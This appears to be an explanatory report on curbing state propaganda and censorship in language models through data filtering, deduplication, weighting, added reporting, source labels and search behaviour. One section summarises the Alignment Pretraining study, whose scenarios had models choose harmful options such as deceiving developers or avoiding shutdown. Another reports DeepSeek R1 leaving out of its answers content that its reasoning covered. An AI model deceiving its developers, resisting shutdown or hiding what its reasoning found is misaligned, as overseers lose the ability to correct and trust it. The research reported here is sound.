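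Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the model's reasoning used keywords from the question but its answer used none of them. This happened most often with topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and never with those about technology or the environment.

It also never happened with the 20 uncensored topics the researchers used for comparison, but 20 is too few to prove much. Even if the true rate for those topics were also 11%, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no cases. The stronger evidence is that, across all the answers, a typical answer about an uncensored topic kept more of the keywords.

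The keywords came from the question, so their appearance in the reasoning doesn't prove the model knew anything about the topic. To look for missing content, Qiu and colleagues had another DeepSeek model, V3, write an answer from R1's reasoning, then compared it with R1's own answer. R1's answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and sometimes added language that resembled state propaganda. V3 may have added knowledge of its own, but the comparison shows what R1 could plausibly have written from its reasoning.

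If a filter had kept the model from learning about a topic, its reasoning would probably be vague or wrong as well. Researchers might be able to distinguish missing knowledge from suppression by adapting O'Brien and colleagues' test with supplied abstracts. They could put a short, accurate article about a censored event in the prompt and ask about the event. A model that lacked the knowledge should now answer well, as the filtered biology models did, while a model trained to suppress it might still avoid the subject.

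Outside developers can often reverse suppression applied after training in a downloadable model with a modest amount of further training, because the model still contains the knowledge. To replace knowledge that a filter removed, they have to find the missing text and train on enough of it.

An error message may not come from the model itself, because a separate program can screen requests before they reach it. Someone who downloads the model can run it without that program. An audit of a company's online service should therefore count errors separately, as Qiu and colleagues did, and repeat the questions that caused them on a downloaded copy.

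### Covert state text, partisan opinion and false claims

The case for filtering is strongest for news that a government wrote and a newspaper printed as its own. People of different parties could accept a rule against such news, and deleting the unsigned copies needn't remove the government's signed statements, so a model can still learn the official position. But the effect on the model's preferences is unproven, and some of the wording would remain in other documents. Post-training would still be necessary, particularly in the language of the deleted text.

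Openly partisan opinion is a poor target for a filter because a model needs it to argue each side's case. Consistency training has already produced large gains without deleting any data. If the training goes too far, the developer can correct it within weeks instead of waiting for the next pretraining run.

False claims that are specific and appear in few documents are the most similar to the biology content that filters remove. A filter can keep a model from learning about an invented massacre during pretraining, but a user or a search engine can still supply the story later. A model that never saw the hoax or its rebuttals may then be easier to fool, so the filter should leave fact-checks in the corpus.

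| Text | In the corpus | In post-training | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert state text | Remove most unsigned copies if a trial with paired models shows a benefit. Keep signed statements and independent reporting. | Train the model to give consistent answers in all its languages. | Compare answers across languages, and check that the model can still state and attribute the government's position. |
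| Open partisan opinion | Keep it. | Use consistency training, with topics from each country where people use the model. | Use paired requests, and ask each party's supporters how well the model makes their case. |
| False factual claims | Remove fabricated reports of checkable events if the filter spares accurate ones. Keep fact-checks. | Train on corrections of claims that are too widespread to remove. | Ask about the events with web search off, then again with a false article in the prompt. |

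## Keeping the text and changing how the model uses it

A developer who deletes scripted news to make a model less slanted also deletes the best record of what the government claims. Other methods keep at least one copy of the text. The developer can remove duplicates, train on some sources less often, add independent reporting, or label each document with its source. None of these methods controls what a chatbot reads when it searches the web.

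### Fewer copies or less weight

Suppose 1,000 newspapers print the same scripted article about a new dam, and 50 reporters write their own accounts. Several changes would alter how much of the training text about the dam is scripted:

| Training text about the dam | Scripted | Independent | Scripted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| After removing duplicates | 1 | 50 | 2% |
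| The same, if 200 newspapers had rewritten the article | 201 | 50 | 80% |
| The same, if no newspaper rewrote it but the 50 accounts were copies of one agency report | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All copies kept, with scripted ones at a weight of 1/20 | 1,000 (counting as 50) | 50 | 50% |

Deduplication is the easiest of these methods to defend, because the rule doesn't mention propaganda or any government, and most developers already apply it for other reasons. But it only works on close copies, so it wouldn't catch 1,000 different articles that a government scripted about the dam. It can also reduce the amount of independent journalism in the training data.

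In CulturaX, most documents that matched Chinese state news shared passages with it rather than reprinting whole articles, so removing duplicate documents would leave most of them in place. A developer could delete the repeated passages instead, but this would also remove official statements from reports that quote them.

Weighting changes how often the training program draws a document. If *S* is the number of scripted documents, *I* the number of independent ones and *w* the weight on each scripted document, the scripted share is

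*wS* / (*wS* + *I*).

In the dam example, a weight of 1/20 makes the two sides equal, and a weight of 1/180 reduces the scripted share to 10%. The Olmo 3 team already used weights of this kind when it repeated its highest-quality text.

Like a blocklist of official domains, a weight on those domains would miss most of the matching documents in CulturaX. A weight based on matching wording would reach far more of them. There seems to be no published experiment on how either kind of weight changes a model's political answers.

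### Adding independent reporting

Adding text reduces the scripted share of the training data without removing or changing the scripted documents. It could help most where reliable text is scarce. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda exploits gaps in the information available online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

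Independent reporting tends to be scarcest in the languages where developers need to add more of it. About a tenth of the Uyghur pages in the FineWeb corpora come from government-controlled outlets. To halve that share only by adding text from other sources, a developer would have to double the amount of Uyghur text. Translation could supply some of the new text, but translated news mostly covers what interested its original readers. The largest existing source might also be a broadcaster funded by another government, and the developer would have to decide whether it counts as independent.

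### An experiment with text about AI

The best evidence that adding text can work better than filtering comes from research on AI behavior, not politics. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on stories about badly behaved AI systems would make it behave badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

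One model trained on the ordinary corpus. For a second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. Two other models trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved well in one model's invented documents and badly in the other's.

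The researchers then put each model in thousands of short scenarios and had it choose between two actions, one of which was harmful but useful to the AI, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. These are the shares of harmful choices before post-training:

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Scenarios that they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
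| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters more because the researchers had written thousands of documents for each scenario in the left-hand column. Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone.

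The effect persisted after every model went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, a result similar to that of the 4chan experiment.

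A developer may not need a whole new pretraining run to try this. Tice and colleagues trained one model on invented text containing good examples throughout pretraining, and another on about a tenth as much of this text, added only in the last 1%. After post-training, the first model made harmful choices 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%.

With this method, average scores on seven general tests fell by two to four percentage points. The score of the model trained on good examples throughout fell from 85% to 74% on one set of science questions. The researchers could afford only one run of each model, so some of these drops may be due to chance. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use, and their test of behaviour, a choice between two written options, was crude.

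The results may not carry over to politics. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't deceive its developers, but a developer applying the method to political questions would have to decide which answers about the dam count as good examples. The invented documents also described how an AI acts, whereas independent reporting describes events. A closer political equivalent would be stories in which an AI assistant answers disputed questions fairly.

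The good examples may still be a useful guide. Many described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it, while the filtered model had seen almost nothing about such situations. For the dam, the equivalent might be a report that states the government's claims in full and then compares them with what residents and engineers said.

### Labelling documents with their source

Labelling keeps every document at full weight and adds information about its source. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues used a method called conditional training, which puts a score from an automatic judge in front of each piece of text. The model still learned from low-scoring text, but associated it with a low score. When a prompt began with a high score, the model then produced text that people preferred.

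Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled documents with their web domains instead of scores. For the first 90% of training, they put a line naming the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. For the last 10%, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them. This last stage was needed because a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when given no label, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

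With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7, the same as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Putting a web address in the prompt also gave users some control over the model. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with 4chan's. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic.

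A model trained with a political version of this method might learn what state media claim about the dam without giving those claims as its default answer. But several results suggest that labelling each page with its web address wouldn't be enough.

- **The address can hide the author.** A scripted story on a machinery manufacturer's site would carry the manufacturer's address. A developer could instead label documents whose wording matches government scripts. Topic labels written by a language model worked about as well as addresses in Gao and colleagues' tests, so labels based on a document's content are possible.
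- **The model may not learn what the label means.** Random codes worked as well as real addresses, so the higher scores came from learning which documents belong together. They aren't evidence that the model knew anything about the publishers.
- **The training works in one direction.** It rewarded the model for predicting text from a label, not a label from text. A moderator who wants to know whose position a passage contains needs the reverse. Khalifa and colleagues (2024) put an identifier after each document instead, so that a model could trace what it knew to a source, which seems closer to what a moderator needs.

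Short questions may be a particular problem. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial text generated from formal grammars, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at working out what kind of text they were dealing with when the prompt was short, but caught up when it was longer. If the same weakness appears in real language, a labelled model might be worse at telling whether a question like "Was the dam a success?" calls for a reporter's account or an official's.

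Text that comes late in training tends to have more influence, so scripted news in the unlabelled last stage could undo some of the benefit of labelling. A developer could leave it out of that stage and keep it in the labelled one. Gao and colleagues trained only on English text and didn't study post-training, so it's unclear whether a finished assistant would still use the labels.

### What web search brings back

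Reporters Without Borders showed that a chatbot with web search can easily bypass any of these changes to the corpus. In June and August 2026, the organization asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, when asked, supplied headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts from sanctioned Russian state-run outlets without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some of these summaries came after the chatbot had encountered web pages explicitly identifying the outlets as sanctioned. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

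The test shows what a user who wants RT's articles can get. It doesn't measure how often RT influences answers to ordinary questions, and The Insider doesn't report how many requests it made, so readers can't calculate a rate. The test also doesn't show whether any of the companies had removed RT from their training data, but removing it wouldn't have prevented these results because the chatbots could fetch the articles.

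Chatbots also cite such outlets when users don't ask for them by name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked four chatbots questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased in Russia's favour produced more of these citations.

A chatbot can cite a source without accepting its claim. For its August 2026 report, NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question about each story was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, they rejected the false claim about three quarters of the time.

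To meet NPR's fairly high standard, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI lost credit because its answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France treated a fake magazine report as real and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. In a separate comparison, the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often.

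All the stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so filtering a corpus collected before then couldn't have removed them. For new propaganda, the quality of the search results and the model's ability to judge them matter more than the corpus. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or those stories may have had little reliable coverage.

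The test was small and entirely in English. Each story accounted for nearly 7% of the questions, so a few unusual stories could have shifted the average noticeably. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. NewsGuard, which sells its data to AI companies, supplied both the stories and the fact-checks used to judge the answers. NPR didn't repeat the questions without web search, so it's unclear how much of the result came from search and how much from training.

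A developer could also block the outlets in search, but covert sources would get through. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot had cited AmigoNews.net. A French government agency says employees of Chinese state media run that site and 12 other fake news sites. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions.

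Labels could help in search too. If a search tool attached a note about ownership and sanctions to each page before the model read it, someone studying RT could still get a summary and would know where it came from. The tool would need to use the same definition of state media as the training labels, or the chatbot could describe the same article in two ways.

### Is a low weight different from deletion?

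An editor whose newspaper receives a weight of 1/180 might reasonably say that this amounts to deletion. Somebody still decided that the newspaper should have less influence, and that decision is harder to see than a blocked domain. The training-data summary required in Europe ranks domains by how much text a crawler collected, so a newspaper could appear near the top even if its weight were close to zero.

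The reply is that the position stays available to the model. A user can still ask for the government's case, and if the developer made a mistake, post-training can build on what the model still knows of the newspaper's arguments. Every corpus also has weights, even if they only reflect how many copies of each article the crawler found.

That reply is strongest for labelling, which leaves all the text in place, and for deduplication, which applies the same rule to everyone. It is weaker for source weights, because a position can be in the corpus but too rare for the model to learn well. A developer can check this by training models with several different weights and prompting each to write the government's case for the dam. If a model trained with a weight of 1/180 writes the case no better than one trained without the articles, the editor is right.

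Labels involve political choices too. Marking RT as state media but leaving a broadcaster funded by the developer's own government unmarked would teach the model to treat them differently. Starting every conversation with the address of a favoured newspaper would also be a political choice. A developer that uses weights or labels should therefore publish them and accept appeals against them, as it would for a blocklist.
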